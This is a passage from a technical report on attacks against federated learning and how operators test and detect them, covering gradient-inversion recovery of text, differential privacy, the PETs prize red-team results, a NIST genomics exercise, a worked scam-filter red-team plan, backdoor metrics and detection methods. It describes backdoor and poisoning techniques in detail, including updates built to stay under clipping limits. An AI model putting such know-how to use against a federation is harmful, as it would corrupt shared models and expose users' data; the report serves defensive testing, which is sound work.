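Clipping made no difference, and neither did varying the number of local steps and the learning rate. Adding random noise to the gradient reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. An operator would still have to find out how much that noise reduces the model's accuracy, and whether an attack designed to cope with noise would do better.

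The attack works fully only on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which two parts of each layer run side by side instead of one after the other. On GPT-2, a reduced version produced 57 candidate sentences, of which 38 were right. Recovery was complete for texts of up to 48 tokens but fell sharply at 96, where a third of the accepted sentences were wrong, so the "100% precision" in the abstract does not hold in every test.

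Recovery also approaches zero as the average covers more text. The largest test had about 65,000 tokens, while a round of 6,500 phones with 100 tokens each would have 650,000. Phones also rarely take part in consecutive rounds. The attack is therefore more dangerous for small groups of organisations that fine-tune a language model together, since each receives every version of the model.

### Images and a Swedish pilot

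For images, the evidence is more reassuring. Valadi and colleagues tested modern classifiers and object detectors against an honest-but-curious server and concluded that reconstruction by gradient matching is improbable in well-optimised modern systems, even when a client trains on a single image. One of the three detectors was vulnerable, but only when clients trained it in a mode meant for using a finished model. The study's conclusion does not cover malicious servers, or attackers who have learned from similar images what the private ones should look like. An attacker with a large public collection of chest X-rays might therefore have more success reconstructing a hospital's private X-rays.

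Poor evidence about these risks can end a useful project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy authority concluded that the model's parameters might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, though not easily, and the project went no further. The pilot used tables of patient data, so results on photographs or film reviews could not have settled whether such extraction was possible. An exercise on the pilot's own model with artificial patients would have provided better evidence.

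### Differential privacy as a defence

Adding noise stopped the attack on sentences, but a result against one attack is no guarantee against the next. Differential privacy is a way of adding noise that limits what any attacker can learn. Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, gives the standard definition. Let K be a training procedure with some randomness in it, D₁ and D₂ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. K is ε-differentially private if:

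Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε). With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and with ε = 1 it is 2.7. With ε = 10 it is about 22,000, and with ε = 200 it is a number with 87 digits, which guarantees nothing in practice. (Methods for training neural networks usually allow a small extra probability that the limit fails.)

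To limit each record's influence, the training software shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length. It then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum, which hides the influence that remains. The same clipping limits poisoning when it is applied to whole clients instead of single records. Clients have to trust the server if it adds the noise, but adding the noise themselves before sending their updates protects them from the server too.

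Differential privacy is also the natural defence against membership inference. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on, and attackers look for that difference. Differential privacy adds noise that reduces the difference but also makes the model less accurate, so operators are tempted to choose a large ε, which adds less noise. The mathematical guarantee is then too weak to be useful, and operators have to rely on experiments.

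### The UK-US prize challenge

The British and American governments ran two parallel competitions in 2022 and 2023 to develop private forms of federated learning. "Blue teams" built the systems, and independent "red teams" attacked the best of them. The combined prize pool was $1.6 million, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge*.

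The two tasks used artificial data. In the financial task, a payment network and its banks had to work together to detect suspicious transactions in data supplied by Swift. The network held the transactions, and the banks held account information, including a flag that marked an account as normal or abnormal. In the pandemic task, several organisations had to predict each person's risk of infection. The University of Virginia supplied a simulated population based on the state of Virginia. Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* describes it as over seven million people with nine weeks of daily contacts.

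Blue teams in the American competition had from October 2022 to late January 2023 to turn their proposals into working software. DrivenData, which hosted the competition, ran each system in a simulated federation, with the data split among different numbers of clients. Teams submitted eleven complete systems, and seven of them went to the red teams, four for finance and three for the pandemic. All the top teams used differential privacy, and most added cryptography such as secure aggregation.

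DrivenData's *Problem Description* sets out the British rules for the attacks. Red teams first received the blue teams' white papers, practice data and technical specifications, but did not yet know which systems they would attack. When the attack period began, the organisers assigned each team no more than five targets and gave it:

- the source code for training and for making predictions, with the software environment needed to run it
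- all the trained models and their predictions on test data
- a recording of all traffic between clients and server during the simulated training
- the evaluation data, divided among clients as in the original run.

For each target, the red team had to submit working code and a report of up to four pages. The report had to identify the privacy claims under test, the assumptions behind the attack and possible remedies. Judges scored each submission out of 100:

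| Criterion | Points | What the judges asked |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 40 | How completely does the attack break or test the privacy claims? |
| Realism | 30 | How hard would it be to carry out in practice? |
| Generality | 20 | Would it work on other systems? |
| Novelty | 10 | How far does it improve on known attacks? |

The American judges used the same four criteria, and the American attack period lasted two and a half weeks in February 2023. The results also counted towards the blue teams' prizes under DrivenData's *Competition Rules*.

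### What the red teams found

A group from ETH Zurich won the American red-team prize. In the financial task, it focused on the banks' account flags and reported attacks that recovered them with "near-perfect accuracy" and worked on a range of systems. Each flag is a single yes-or-no value, but an attacker who recovers it learns whether the bank considers that customer abnormal.

This result is hard to evaluate because the team's published summary gives neither the share of abnormal accounts nor the number of them that the attack found. If 99% of accounts were normal, a program that always answered "normal" would be right 99% of the time without recovering anything. Two team members, Dekoninck and Dimitrov, write in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* (2023) that a non-disclosure agreement prevents them from giving details.

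In the pandemic task, the ETH team asked whether the systems were worth attacking. It found that they predicted infections poorly, no better than models each participant could train alone. A participant who trains alone sends no updates from which an attacker could extract records. If a federated model is no more accurate than a local one, its participants take that privacy risk without benefit.

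Dekoninck and Dimitrov write that they were able to "significantly compromise" every system they evaluated. They also describe some of these systems as relatively secure but close to random in their predictions, so "compromise" evidently doesn't always mean that private data leaked. They were surprised by how many designs were flawed because the builders had misunderstood the requirements or how the parties would interact. They recommend that every evaluation include both generic attacks, such as their own TabLeak, and a search for weaknesses specific to the system.

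The runner-up, Entmoot, consisted only of the physician Anthony Cardillo. He considered the underlying cryptography "rock-solid" and read the source code line by line for mistakes in applying it. Blackbird Labs, in third place, imitated criminals who want money and looked for errors that would let them recover the original data. Their public summaries describe these methods but not the findings.

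In NIST's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Michael Fenton of Trūata, the company that won the British red-team contest, similarly says that most of the systems the company saw had small but critical design flaws that could expose private data. He blames the habit of adding privacy features to existing systems to save time and money. Mat Weldon of Britain's Office for National Statistics adds that these systems are harder to red-team than to design, because each is custom-built and every part needs its own test.

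### What the challenge left untested

The challenge tested privacy and not poisoning, because the judges scored attacks on privacy claims. Red teams had the training code and the divided data, so they could have tried rerunning the training with a false update. A malicious client can encrypt a poisoned update as easily as an honest one, yet ZS_RDE_AI, an American prizewinner in the pandemic task, wrote that encrypting its updates would help against model poisoning. Red teams had little reason to point out this problem under the scoring rules.

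The attackers had more access than most real ones would. A curious client sees its own traffic and the shared model, but not every message in the federation. Giving a red team this much access makes sense when time is short, because it helps the team find flaws that a patient attacker might eventually find. However, a successful attack then does not show who could carry it out in practice, which is presumably why realism counted for 30 points.

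Even with this access, two and a half weeks is a short time to analyse several custom-built systems, so failing to find a leak is weak evidence that none exists. Organisers also assigned the targets, so blue teams competing for the same prize could face red teams of unequal skill. Dekoninck and Dimitrov warn that a red team interested only in breaking systems will produce biased reports. The scoring partly allowed for this, since an attack could earn points for testing a claim as well as for breaking it.

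Artificial data are enough to show that a program leaks an account flag, but they are less useful for estimating how much a model reveals about real patients with rare conditions. A simulation also leaves out the staff, networks and old software of real organisations. NIST's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, the last post in a joint British and American series, acknowledges that the challenge did not cover real data held in several jurisdictions.

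### The 2025 genomics exercise

In a later exercise, NIST (2025) invited the public to attack federated models trained on genetic data, in a setting where clients could not trust the central server. The exercise used soybean genes and, in its second part, dog genes to avoid exposing anyone's genetic data.

Bertoli, who took part, describes the soybean problem, in which four clients trained models to predict seed coat colour from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker controlled the server and had the help of one client. For each of 73 plants, red teams had to say which client, if any, had trained on that plant's record. NIST offered models trained without noise, with noise at ε = 200, and with noise at ε = 10.

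Bertoli's attack combined seven standard membership tests with the size of the model's error. The table shows its results and the accuracy of models he trained separately to measure how much the noise degraded them. The middle column gives the results for the colluding client with at most one false alarm allowed. Of that client's 116 labelled records, 13 were true members.

| Noise | Plants assigned correctly, of 73 | Members identified, of 13 | Accuracy of the federated model |
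|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 6 | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 28 | 4 | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 18 | 0 | 16–47% |

Random guessing would assign about 19 plants correctly and give the model an accuracy of about 25%. A simpler test based on the model's error alone identified 12 of the 13 members without noise, but none with ε = 200. An operator that tried only this test would have wrongly concluded that ε = 200 was enough.

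Mitchell (2025) reported in *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* that most teams re-identified 20% to 30% of records, even from the models with noise. Guessing would achieve roughly the same rate.

The organisers' account, NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), is less favourable to differential privacy than Bertoli's. It reports that the most successful membership attacks worked about equally well at all three settings, and that the best attack on the most vulnerable client was right 80% of the time. Bertoli's scores cover all the clients together, which may explain part of the difference. With only 73 plants, small gaps between scores also mean little.

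In both accounts, the noise made the models less useful. NIST's presenters say that "we lost utility before we gained privacy", meaning that some models could no longer do their task but still revealed who was in the training data. Genetic data are a hard case, because a hospital may have 50 patients with a condition and millions of data points for each. The result may not apply to a keyboard model trained on millions of phones.

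Reconstruction was less successful at first. Most of any genome matches a public reference, so copying the reference would score well without revealing anything about an individual. NIST therefore scored attackers on about 30 highly variable genes, which together could identify more than 80% of individuals. Accuracy was below 10% on the soybean data. Anthropic's Claude and a team from the research organisation MITRE, working separately on the dog data, each took account of how the data were encoded and reached up to 40%. One entrant in the exercise had also used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's default model, to build a highly successful attack. The low soybean scores may therefore reflect the attackers' methods more than how well the models protected the data.

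NIST's presenters recommend reducing the number of genetic variables before training. A simpler learning task can tolerate more noise, so the operator can choose a smaller ε and still have a model that works.

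## How is a red-team exercise on a federated pipeline planned, run and scored?

The organisers of the privacy contests chose the targets, the attackers' access and the scoring rules before the attacks began. An operator testing its own federation has to make those choices itself. It should start with the harm, because that determines which attacker is worth imitating, and the attacker determines which parts of the pipeline the test must include.

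### The harm

A usable red-team objective names a wrong output and a way to count it. "Test the federation for poisoning" does neither, so it is too vague to plan or score. Suppose a model on people's phones flags scam text messages. The red team might ask whether someone who controls some of the phones can make the model mark scams as safe when they mention a certain delivery company. The attack success rate is then the share of those scams that the model marks as safe. An unattacked model will also miss some, so the team measures its miss rate first. If the unattacked model misses 6% and the attacked model misses 9%, the attack accounts for only three percentage points.

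A badly chosen score can make a failed attack look successful. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) describes how this could have happened in the genomics exercise. The models received each gene value as four binary digits, one 1 and three 0s. An attacker who guessed 0 everywhere would get three-quarters of the digits right without identifying a single gene. When NIST gave credit for zeros, accuracy came close to the share of zeros, but accuracy on the identifying genes in the soybean data was below 10%.

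### The attacker's role, budget and knowledge

An attacker's role is its position in the federation. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for simulating attacks, distinguishes malicious clients, hackers who alter updates in transit, and a "sybil" that controls many clients and can see the whole system. Other attackers, such as a curious server, only observe.

The budget covers the number of clients, the rounds available and the attacker's skill. The plan must specify whether the clients are fake or compromised, since their prices are very different. Published attacks are a sensible starting point. *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of proposals for protecting AI systems from backdoors, cites a 1997 American military exercise in which the defences proved inadequate even though the red team used only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment.

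A red team can use Zhang and colleagues' classification of attacks as a checklist for what the attacker knows. It sorts attacks by whether they require knowledge of the training data, the training process, honest clients' updates, other malicious clients' updates or the server's defence. Running the same attack at two levels of knowledge can show which information helps the attacker. For example, if a backdoor works only when the attacker knows the clipping limit, the operator has a reason to stop sending that limit to every client.

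The red team also needs data to practise on, and the organisers need unseen data to score it on. In the genomics exercise, entrants received some records that clients might have used in training, some that no client had used, and an unlabelled set for scoring. NIST also limited them to three submissions, which restricts how much a team can learn about the hidden answers from its scores. Bertoli measured 90.8% accuracy when he tested his attack on the colluding client's labelled records, but it assigned only 39 of the 73 scoring records correctly. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the scoring task was the harder one and required naming the right client out of four, or none. Even so, an operator that saw only the first figure would have been misled about the attack's performance.

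Bertoli settled doubtful cases in his original entry by looking at charts, and later replaced this step with a fixed rule. An operator should ask its red team for a fixed rule from the start, so that it can repeat the attack after changing a defence.

### The layer under attack

An attack on a federation passes through several layers, and the team can test each one separately.

| Layer | Example of a test | What success would show |
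|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Register emulated phones as genuine ones | Device checks admit fake clients |
| Client software | Run an altered app that skips a safety step | The server relies on a step that clients can omit |
| Local data | Relabel scam messages as safe | Normal training turns false labels into a backdoor |
| Update channel | Alter an update in transit, or send an old one again | The server accepts messages it should reject |
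| Aggregation | Send harmful updates within the size limit | The aggregation rule lets the attack through |
| Release | Submit a backdoored checkpoint for approval | Release tests miss the backdoor |

Testing the layers separately saves time because the team can build a backdoored checkpoint on its own computers and give it to the release testers without first defeating enrolment and aggregation. A test of the whole chain then shows whether an attacker could get past every layer in turn.

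Simulators often cover only part of this chain. To simulate model poisoning, FedSecurity changes the clients' models on the server just before aggregation. This is convenient for comparing aggregation rules, but it does not test enrolment, the client software or the upload. The method can also give the attacker every honest update, which a real client would not have.

### The cohorts

The simulated clients should differ in the ways real ones do. For the genomics exercise, NIST grouped the records by some of their less obvious genetic differences to give each client a slightly different mix. Some clients had about 50 records and others about 200.

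NIST also set the privacy noise low enough that every client's model, except the smallest client's, reached at least 70% accuracy on its training data. A minimum accuracy keeps the red team from wasting time on a useless model. An operator should measure accuracy on separate data, though, because a model can memorise its training records and still fail on new ones.

The plan should test poisoning twice with the same number of attackers, once with them placed at random and once with them all in a single cohort, such as clients on one phone model. It should also include an honest cohort with unusual data, to see whether the defence excludes it. Han and colleagues found that nearly all existing defences reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks, so every exercise also needs a run with the defence on and no attackers, with results reported for each cohort.

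### What public guidance covers

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, can help a team notice steps it has forgotten. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate goals. For the scam filter, "resource development" would include buying phones, "initial access" would include enrolling them, and "AI attack staging" would include preparing the backdoor. ATLAS also labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, which helps a team with little time decide what to try first.

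MITRE's ATLAS catalogue fits federations less well. Its *Poison Training Data* entry describes attackers who alter a dataset through the supply chain or after gaining access to the system. A malicious hospital in a federation already has legitimate access, and it can alter its update without changing any data. The ATLAS definition of "defense evasion" concerns AI-enabled security software such as malware detectors, so it poorly describes an update designed to stay within a clipping limit.

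Guemmah and colleagues compared ATLAS with 126 articles on federated learning published between 2021 and 2025. They found considerable weaknesses in ATLAS's coverage and proposed extensions. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, but the growth it highlights is in attacks on AI agents and large language models (MITRE, 2026).

Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists the four main classes of attack in NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. A federation can pass a poisoning test and still leak private data. NIST's webinar applies some of these classes to federated learning and includes attackers who manipulate updates to plant backdoors. Once the operator knows the class of attack, they still have to decide how many clients to compromise, which cohort those clients belong to and whose permission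 the test needs.

Shared software is also incomplete. NIST's open-source test platform, Dioptra, saves a snapshot of each experiment so others can repeat it, but the examples in the webinar are mainly attacks on ordinary image classifiers. An operator would probably have to add the federation through Dioptra's plug-ins. The Flower platform's developers asked users in a forum post, *Security Research Primitives and Attack Simulations in Flower*, which attacks to support first and how to evaluate them in a standard way.

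### Simulation, test federation or live system

An operator can run an exercise in three settings.

| | Simulation | Test federation | Marked clients in the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs | Simulated clients on the operator's computers | A separate copy of the pipeline, with volunteers' or the operator's own devices | The real pipeline, including a few clients the operator controls |
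| Can show | How results vary with the attack, the attacker's share and chance | Problems with enrolment, app versions, dropouts and staff procedures | Whether the real checks and alarms respond |
| Cannot show | Faults in the real app, network or procedures | The behaviour of millions of phones and rare cohorts | The safe limit for a large or long attack |
| Main danger | False confidence | A test model reaching the live system | Harm to users |

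Hundreds of repeated runs are practical only in simulation, but shrinking a federation changes the attackers' share of clients and how often they appear. If 0.1% of phones are compromised and each round uses 1,000 phones, a real federation has one attacker per round on average. In a simulated federation of 100 clients with ten per round, even a single attacker makes up 1% of clients, and it appears in only one round out of ten on average. A better simulation draws the number of attackers in each round from the real federation's figures and creates only the 1,000 clients taking part in that round, which preserves both the attackers' share and how often they appear.

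A test federation adds real devices and connections. Han and colleagues ran one experiment on devices from Theta Network instead of simulating every client on one machine. *AI Integrity*, which is about leading AI companies, recommends using isolated computing clusters, replicas of the training pipeline and representative checkpoints instead of production systems. This is good advice for federations too, although the data on two million phones is much harder to copy than a server. The paper also notes uncertainty about how to red-team the poisoning of a language model's pretraining data. A consortium that fine-tunes a public model should therefore not assume that an exercise on its own clients has tested the model it started from.

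The operator can enrol a few of its own phones in the live system as marked clients and keep a confidential list of them. In one cautious design, the server calculates two results each round, one with the marked clients' updates and one without. It sends users' phones only the result without those updates. The other result goes to isolated storage, where the team measures what the attack would have done.

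This design shows whether the live system accepts the updates and raises an alarm, but it can't show a backdoor growing over many rounds, because every round starts from a clean model. Testing that growth would require honest users' phones to download and train a poisoned model. Under secure aggregation, the server also can't remove the marked updates from the sum. It could put the marked clients in a separate group, but their combined update would then be easier to spot than if they were mixed with honest clients.

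### Safeguards for a live test

The operator needs consent from everyone whose device or data the test uses. That includes the owners of the marked clients and, if honest clients will train a poisoned model, the owners of those clients too. A general consent to "help improve the keyboard" would be a poor basis for this. In a hospital federation, every member should agree in writing. The red team should alter a copy of the training data and never the clinical records.

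Test models have to be isolated by technical means, because a label such as "do not release" is easy to overlook. The operator can sign them with a separate key that ordinary phones reject, and keep them in storage that the release system cannot read. The operator should also try to release a harmless test model to confirm that the block works.

The team should write down its stop conditions as numbers before the exercise starts. It might stop if a live checkpoint loses more than half a percentage point of accuracy, if a marked update enters the clean result, or if a real incident begins. The accuracy loss should stop the exercise automatically, and at least two people outside the red team should be able to stop it by hand.

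Finally, the operator should practise restoring the system before the first marked client connects. If the server keeps a history of each client's updates, as FoolsGold does, or adjusts its clipping limit over time, the operator should save the history or limit along with the model's parameters. After a poisoned round, either could affect later rounds even with a clean model. In the rehearsal, the operator should restore everything that was saved, run a few rounds and check that the results match those from before the test.

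### Why one final success rate misleads

Many papers report the attack success rate after the last round. That figure may be unusually high if the server happened to select several attackers just before training ended, or unusually low if it had selected none for a while. It also doesn't measure the model's accuracy on its normal task, so an attack that wrecks the model can look as effective as one that nobody would notice.

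For their measurement library, TFLlib, Chen and colleagues instead use the last tenth of training. Let T be the number of rounds, m a tenth of T, and aₜ the attack success rate after round t. Taking both sums over the last m rounds:

BSA = (1/m) Σ aₜ

BSV = √( (1/m) Σ (aₜ − BSA)² )

BSA, or backdoor specificity accuracy, is the average success rate. BSV is the standard deviation of that rate across rounds. The V stands for variance, but the formula takes the square root. ACC and ACCV are the same two calculations for ordinary accuracy.

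The published formula starts its sums one round too early. With 500 rounds, it adds 51 values and divides by 50, so an attack that always succeeded would score 102%. The version above corrects this.

The table below shows the last five rounds of two invented attacks on a model that trains for 50 rounds. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then ordinary accuracy.

| Round | Attack A | Attack B |
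|---|---|---|
| 46 | 20% / 84% | 68% / 85% |
| 47 | 35% / 82% | 72% / 84% |
| 48 | 10% / 85% | 70% / 85% |
| 49 | 25% / 83% | 69% / 86% |
| 50 | 90% / 66% | 71% / 85% |

For attack A, BSA is (20 + 35 + 10 + 25 + 90) / 5 = 36%. The differences from that average are −16, −1, −26, −11 and +54. Their squares add up to 3,970, a fifth of that is 794, and the square root gives a BSV of 28.2 points. The other values follow in the same way:

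| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 90% | 71% |
| BSA | 36% | 70% |
| BSV | 28.2 points | 1.4 points |
| ACC | 80% | 85% |
| ACCV | 7.1 points | 0.6 points |

Attack B is more dangerous because it works in every round and barely affects ordinary accuracy, even though attack A has a higher final success rate.

Averages over the last tenth can be misleading because users receive a single checkpoint. If the operator releases the checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy, users get the model from round 48 under attack A, with a success rate of 10%, and from round 49 under attack B, with 69%. If the operator always releases the last checkpoint, the success rate under attack A is 90%. The exercise should therefore also report the success rate of the model that the operator would have released.

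For untargeted attacks, TFLlib subtracts the attacked model's accuracy from a clean model's accuracy in each round, then computes the average and spread of this accuracy drop over the last tenth of the rounds. This requires a matching clean run.

### What the TFLlib experiment found

Chen and colleagues used these measures to compare backdoors under ideal and more practical conditions. Each simulated federation had 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious. In each round, the server selected ten clients at random and averaged their updates without any defence.

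| Data | Datasets | Rounds | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR10 (photographs), FEMNIST (handwriting) | 2,000 | Up to six |
| Text | IMDB (film reviews), AG News (news articles) | 500 | Four |
| Tables | Purchase100 (shopping), Texas100 (hospital stays) | 500 | Four |

The four attacks used on all types of data were model replacement, the distributed backdoor, the edge-case backdoor and Neurotoxin. The image tests added CerP, in which attackers coordinate their poisoned examples, and A3FL, which adapts during training.

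Under ideal conditions, all clients had similar data, similar computing power and reliable connections. Under practical conditions, the mix of classes differed between clients, weaker devices did less training, and some updates failed to arrive. FEMNIST, however, kept its original division of data by client under both conditions.

The attacks were less reliable overall under practical conditions, but several remained strong on both text datasets and on CIFAR10. The edge-case backdoor stayed effective on Texas100 at every share of attackers tested, while model replacement largely failed on Purchase100.

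Success also varied considerably from round to round on both image datasets and both tabular datasets. More attackers did not always produce a stronger backdoor. Reporting only the final success rate would also have hidden the collapse in ordinary accuracy that came with the distributed backdoor on Purchase100.

The experiment is good evidence that results from idealized simulations may not carry over to a real federation. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks partly to random selection and small attacker shares, but by their own definitions the two conditions differ only in the clients' data, devices and connections. Those three factors changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them weakened the attacks.

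The failure of model replacement needs similar caution. Chen and colleagues rule out scaled-up updates as unrealistic, although scaling is the main feature of that attack. They don't publish the scaling factors or several other attack settings, so the version they tested may have been weaker than the original. They also mention no repeated runs in their description of the set-up, so some of the irregular results could be due to chance.

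The study leaves out defences, so an operator can't learn from it whether clipping or a robust aggregation rule would have stopped the successful attacks. TFLlib includes untargeted attacks, but Chen and colleagues withheld the results for them as incomplete and left privacy attacks for future work.

### A worked exercise plan

This example returns to the scam filter, and all its figures are invented. The federation has two million phones in one country, selects 1,000 per round and trains for 500 rounds. The server clips each update, averages the results and releases the checkpoint with the best accuracy on a validation set. A clean model misses 6% of scams that mention the delivery company.

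| Scenario | Affected phones | Average per round | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 0 | Train normally |
| Altered app | 200 (0.01%) | 0.1 | Send updates built to plant the backdoor |
| False labels | 2,000 (0.1%) | 1 | Run the normal app on relabelled messages |
| Fake clients | 20,000 (1%) | 10 | Send backdoor updates from emulated phones |
| Compromised cohort | 100,000 of one model (5%) | 95 | A pre-installed app relabels messages |
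| Faulty cohort | The same 100,000 | 95 | A bug reverses some labels, with no attacker |

The phones in the cohort are 5% of the federation, but they charge for longer and take part twice as often as the others, so they make up (5 × 2) / (5 × 2 + 95), or 9.5%, of an average round. The last scenario tests whether staff can recognise a harmful update without assuming that somebody sent it on purpose.

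The team simulates each scenario 20 times, with different random choices of clients and data. It runs the altered-app and fake-client scenarios another 20 times with an attacker who knows the clipping limit, for a total of 160 runs. Each attacked run has a clean counterpart with the same random choices. The red team tunes its attacks beforehand on separate runs and never sees the messages used for scoring.

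The operator then runs the two most damaging scenarios on a test federation of 300 volunteers' phones. Last, the operator connects six marked phones to the live system for ten rounds, using the two-result design described above. A phone would normally wait about 2,000 rounds to be selected, so the operator has to select these six deliberately, which means the live test does not test the normal selection process.

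**Thresholds.** The operator fixes these before the first run and compares every attacked run with its clean counterpart:

| Measure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted scams missed by the released model | At most 4 points more, in every run | Over 10 points more in any run |
| The same, averaged over the last 50 rounds | At most 4 points more, in every run | Over 10 points more in any run |
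| Ordinary accuracy of the released model | At most 1 point lower | Over 2 points lower |
| Scams caught in the worst-affected cohort | At most 3 points fewer | Over 5 points fewer |

A result between the two columns leads to 40 more runs and an investigation. The limits depend on how much harm the operator will accept. If a criminal sends 100,000 of these messages, an increase of four percentage points means 4,000 more get through. The team also reports the spread of attack success and of ordinary accuracy, but sets no pass mark for either spread, because a backdoor that works consistently is no better than one that works erratically.

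The results of the altered-app and false-label scenarios determine whether the operator may keep releasing models. The fake-client and cohort scenarios are stress tests. If the model fails one of them, the operator has to show that its staff would catch the problem before release.

Suppose that in the compromised-cohort scenario the released model misses 8% of the targeted scams in 17 runs and 50% in the other three. The scenario fails because in three of the 20 runs the operator would have released a model with a working backdoor, even though the average miss rate of 14.3%, which is 8.3 points above the clean model's, would not count as a failure by itself. Even 20 runs without a failure would be limited evidence. If the true failure rate were 14%, all 20 runs would still pass about one time in 20. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 runs without a failure.

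**What the defenders know.** A small control group, including the privacy officer and someone with authority to stop the exercise, knows the full plan. The staff who monitor training know that the test federation will hold exercises during a certain month, but not the dates, the scenarios or the affected cohort. Some sessions contain no attack, to measure how often the defenders raise false alarms. Nobody serves as both attacker and defender. DrivenData applied the same rule in the American privacy competition.

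The defenders see only the information they would have in the live system. If secure aggregation normally hides individual updates, the control group must keep those updates hidden in the exercise too. For each session, the defenders write down when they became suspicious, which cohort they suspect and what they would do next, and only then learn what happened. Before taking any step that would affect real users, such as blocking a phone model, they call the control group, which tells them whether the alarm is part of the exercise.

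## How can an operator detect an attack and trace it to clients whose data it cannot see?

The operator has to notice that the model is wrong, find the rounds in which it went wrong, and identify the clients responsible. It can do the first two with test data and saved copies of the shared model, even under secure aggregation. To identify a client, it usually needs that client's own updates, which it may have promised never to look at.

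### Noticing that the model is wrong

Overall accuracy can stay high while the model fails one group, as it did with the medical devices described earlier, so the operator should track errors separately for each cohort. This takes a lot of test data from each one. Suppose the scam filter catches 94% of scams. With 100 test scams from one phone model, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so a real drop of three points could be mistaken for chance variation. With 2,500 test scams, the standard error is half a point.

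Tracking many cohorts also produces false alarms. If the operator checks 200 cohorts after each of 500 rounds, and each check has a 1-in-1,000 chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, it can expect 100 false alarms. Retesting on fresh examples will clear most of them.

A hospital group can set aside part of each member's data for these tests, as the Cancer AI Alliance does. An operator whose clients are phones can ask them to test the shared model on their own data and report the error rate, but *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning* points out that this works only if the reports are honest. Taking the median report in each cohort limits the effect of a few dishonest clients, but it doesn't help if an attacker controls the cohort. Cohorts whose data resemble those of compromised clients deserve particular attention, because *A Client-level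 Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) found that clients with such data have a higher risk of backdoor infection.

Testing for a backdoor is harder because the operator doesn't know the trigger. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which compares defences for network intrusion detectors, includes a filter that is given the attacker's trigger, but reports its results only as an upper bound. An operator without that knowledge can still test for unequal treatment, for example by inserting each of 50 company names into 200 scam messages and looking for a name with an unusually high miss rate. This would expose the delivery-company backdoor if the company were on the list, but not a trigger that the operator hadn't thought to test.

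Users may find such a trigger before the operator does. Every model makes mistakes, so one report is weak evidence, but ten reports about the same company are a good reason to write a test for it.

Sudden instability is the easiest sign to monitor, although a slow backdoor may cause none. The operator can watch for a sharp fall in accuracy or an unusually large change in the shared model, and compare the measurements with those from the same hour on earlier days, because the mix of phones varies with the time of day.

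### Finding the rounds in which it went wrong

Suppose users report that the scam filter lets through scams that mention the delivery company. The operator writes 500 test scams of this kind. A clean model misses 6% of them, and the released model, from round 500, misses 48%. The operator has a checkpoint from every tenth round and counts a miss rate above 12% as bad.

A binary search halves the suspicious period with each test. The checkpoint from round 100 is good, so the operator starts halfway between it and the released model:

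1. Round 300 misses 6%, so the fault came later.
2. Round 400 misses 45%, so it came earlier.
3. Round 350 misses 31%, so it came earlier still.
4. Round 320 misses 6%, so it came later.
5. Round 340 misses 22%, so it came earlier.
6. Round 330 misses 9%, which counts as good.

The search points to rounds 331 to 340. However, the standard error with 500 messages is only about one percentage point, so the 9% at round 330 suggests the attack had already begun. The operator should examine rounds 321 to 340.

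Binary search assumes that a fault stays once it has appeared. Backdoors can fade when the attacker is absent and return when the server selects the attacker again. The operator therefore tests all the checkpoints and finds an earlier episode that the search had skipped:

| Checkpoint | Targeted scams missed |
|---|---|
| 170 | 6% |
| 180 | 19% |
| 190 | 13% |
| 200 | 7% |
| 210 to 320 | 6–7% |
| 330 | 9% |
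| 340 | 22% |
| 350 | 31% |

If each test takes seconds, testing everything is better. Binary search is useful when people have to judge the answers.

Comparing the two episodes also narrows the list of suspects. With 1,000 phones per round, about 10,000 phones took part in rounds 171 to 180 and 20,000 in rounds 321 to 340. In a federation of two million phones, only about 100 honest ones would be in both groups by chance. This comparison requires identifiers that last from one episode to the next, and it fails if the attacker used different phones each time. The operator can also compare cohorts, which doesn't require tracking individual phones and can work even if the attacker switched phones. If one phone model usually makes up 9.5% of a round but made up 15% in both episodes, the operator has a lead.

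Saving every model instead of every tenth one takes little storage. At four bytes per parameter, a network with 1.4 million parameters, like the early Gboard one, takes 5.6 MB, so 500 saved models take 2.8 GB.

### FLDetector: is a client consistent over time?

*FLDetector* (2022) looks for clients whose updates don't follow from their earlier ones. An honest client's update depends on its data and the shared model. If the data stay the same and the model moves slightly, the next update should be predictable:

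predicted Δᵢ,ₜ = Δᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

Here Δᵢ,ₜ is client i's update in round t, wₜ is the shared model at the start of that round, and H is the server's estimate, calculated from recent rounds, of how updates change with the model. The server combines each client's prediction errors over several rounds into a suspicion score, groups clients by score, and flags the group with the higher scores.

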